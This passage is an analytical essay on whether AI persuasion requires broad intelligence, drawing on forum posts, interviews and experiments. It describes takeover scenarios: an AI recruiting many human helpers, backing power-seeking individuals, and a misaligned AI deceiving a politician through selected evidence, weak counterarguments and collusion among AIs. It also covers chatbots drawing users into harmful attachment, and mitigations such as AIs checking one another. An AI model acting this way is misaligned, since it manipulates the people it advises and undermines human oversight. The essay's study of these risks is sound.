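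A commenter on the forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* used similar reasoning to predict that AI should surpass people at mathematics before it does so at persuasion, because evolution shaped the human mind much more for persuasion. The commenter doubted this prediction, though, because language models already seemed good at writing legal arguments and at changing minds on a Reddit debate forum. Another commenter replied that such places reward careful argument, which is a different skill from the one Charles Manson used to build his cult.

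Evolution should have made people most careful where being fooled would do them the most harm. People lose nothing by changing their opinion on the state pension age, and in the contests they changed it readily and mostly changed back. When researchers asked for tedious clicking, persuasion had almost no effect. The evolutionary argument is much weaker for someone who has talked to the same chatbot every day for months, because people also evolved to trust their companions.

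Bryan Caplan doubts that words themselves have such power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he said that not even the most incredible intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself: "Words don't work that way." He is almost certainly right about ten words, but Gavalas exchanged thousands of messages with Gemini, which he regarded as his wife. A stranger's inability to persuade someone in one sentence is weak evidence about what a trusted companion could persuade them to do over weeks.

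The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed with Caplan about the ten words but raised a different worry from Holden Karnofsky, that AIs only as capable as smart people could still overwhelm humanity because software can copy itself far faster than people have children. Caplan wasn't worried as long as humans had programmed the AIs to serve human ends. That may be a reason not to worry about AI in general, but it assumes that developers can control their systems' goals, which is a separate question from whether words can persuade.

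Other sceptics point out that a program without money or a body has few favours to trade and few ways to act. One forum writer compares it to a superhuman chess program that is allowed only half its pieces and so loses to a mediocre player. Through text alone, the AI may learn too little about a person to predict them and have too few ways to affect them. People can also end the conversation when they tire of it, and they know they are talking to a machine. Early cinema audiences are said to have ducked at a film of an approaching train, but better films never made them run for the exits, because they knew they were in a cinema.

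The same writer ranks persuasive ability from worse than a decent salesman, through ordinary people and charismatic leaders, to hypnotic influence and complete control of someone's behaviour. Hypnosis seems to work only on willing people, and there may be no sound that could make any listener pick up an axe. The writer would be surprised if an AI did more than match the most charismatic leaders in history and tailor its appeal to each of a great many people. Such an AI would still be an enormously powerful persuader, so this is mainly an argument against the possibility of mind control.

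Some of these limits are already weakening. Agents have bank cards, chatbots have voices, and AI systems can generate images and video.

### Choosing whom to ask

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies to a friend of its author who thought that society would resist an AI seeking power because people, unlike software, notice a new trick and adapt to it. The post answers that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all gained enough power for an AI's purposes without being able to hypnotise a nation. An AI could support several ambitious people at once and give more help to those who made progress. If luck played a large part in these men's success, the AI could depend on it less by trying many times.

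The arithmetic behind this is simple. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Independence is a reasonable assumption when an AI needs a stranger to collect a parcel, since one refusal hardly affects the next person's answer. But it is a bad assumption for a takeover, because if one politician reveals that an AI has tried to recruit him, others will be on their guard, and the AI's operator may switch it off. The friend's point about society adapting is therefore much stronger against large plots than against small favours.

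The post also points to chatbot users who already act for their personas, some despite great harm to themselves, and calls it absurd to think that a superintelligence would have trouble summoning "vast hordes" of helpers. The spiral personas show that some people will work for a chatbot without pay. But nobody knows what share of users such people make up, and the post's expectation that smarter models will win over people who are more typical is a guess. If the people who help are unusual in ways that a smarter model can't change, it might recruit few others.

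One commenter suggested that such an AI wouldn't need to be especially clever. Talented people who would never otherwise have met could gather around a likeable chatbot and do the planning themselves. The GPT-4o campaign partly fits this, since it brought thousands of people together around a model that wasn't directing them. The commenter also thought that the people most useful to an AI, such as engineers and security experts, seemed unusually resistant to becoming attached to one.

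Much of this disagreement is about whether an AI must persuade a particular person or can take anyone who agrees. Caplan describes an AI that has to overcome his refusal, and the task in the AI-box games is similar. But someone who needs a parcel collected can ask another person if the first one refuses. An AI that talks to millions of people may need only ordinary persuasive skill to find helpers, because it is mostly looking for people who are willing to help. It would need far more skill to win over the one engineer who holds a password.

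### Persuasion by a trusted adviser

A very capable AI might persuade people mainly by being right most of the time. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI reports that a long-serving adviser is secretly undermining them. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the mistake proved expensive. Now the chief of staff, a think-tank report and many emails from constituents all seem to support the AI's claim, but AI has influenced all of these sources. When the politician asks for counterarguments, the AI presents the weakest ones it can find.

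The AI gives this politician the false claim among hundreds of useful ones, without anything like a sales pitch, and checking them all would take more time than the AI saves. The post argues that competition makes the problem worse, because politicians who distrust their AI will work more slowly than rivals who don't. It also says an AI is unlikely to convince anyone of something as absurd as 1 + 1 = 3.

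The scenario assumes AIs that outperform people at every kind of remote work and make AI research a hundred times faster. It also assumes that the AI is trying to mislead people, that different AIs may collude, and that nobody has taken precautions. The broad competence is essential because a politician will believe an AI about budgets, colleagues and elections only after it has given good advice on all three. A navigation app can also earn its users' trust, but it can mislead them only about roads.

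A commenter objects that human experts already advise politicians and often exaggerate the dangers in their own field, and democracies have survived this. The commenter would also call the problem a temptation to defer to competent AI, not persuasion. The post's author agrees that the AI might not need to be especially persuasive, but thinks it would have more reach than any human expert. The same system could summarise the politician's documents, advise their colleagues and help write the reports they all read. This still counts as persuasion, and also as manipulation if the AI selects evidence to mislead them.

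The post suggests having AIs with conflicting goals check one another, preventing copies of an AI across a government from sharing one large memory, and publicising any lies that outside testers find. It expresses doubt that these measures would be enough. For example, a politician who watches two AIs disagree may side with the one they prefer.

In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Altman worried that a model that talks with the whole world and learns from it might subtly convince people of something without intending to. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people hard to persuade. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues partly supports Cowen, but people who ask an adviser a direct question are waiting for the answer and may act on it the same day.

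### Why success by a strong model can't settle the question

The leading models of 2026 are broadly capable, so their success can't show whether persuasion *needs* broad capability. When Claude Opus 4.6 raises more money than professional fundraisers, the result looks the same whether it is using much of what it knows about people or only a few techniques that a much smaller system could learn.

Only weaker systems can show that narrow ability is enough. Cicero is the clearest example, though it relied on its partners' own interests and the rules of a game. The small Llama model is a less clear example, because a language model that can discuss hundreds of political issues isn't really narrow, even if it is far below human level at most tasks. ELIZA was certainly narrow, but it only prompted people to keep talking.

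A weak system's failure is hard to interpret too, because the task may require general intelligence or the system may have been poorly trained. The improvement that Cheng and You found in small models is a reason to suspect poor training first. A more informative experiment would randomly assign people to use either a small, specially trained companion or a leading general model for several months, then have each chatbot ask for the same inconvenient but harmless favour. If the small companion got as many people to agree, general intelligence would be unnecessary for that kind of help. A much lower rate of agreement, despite good training, would greatly strengthen the case that it is needed.
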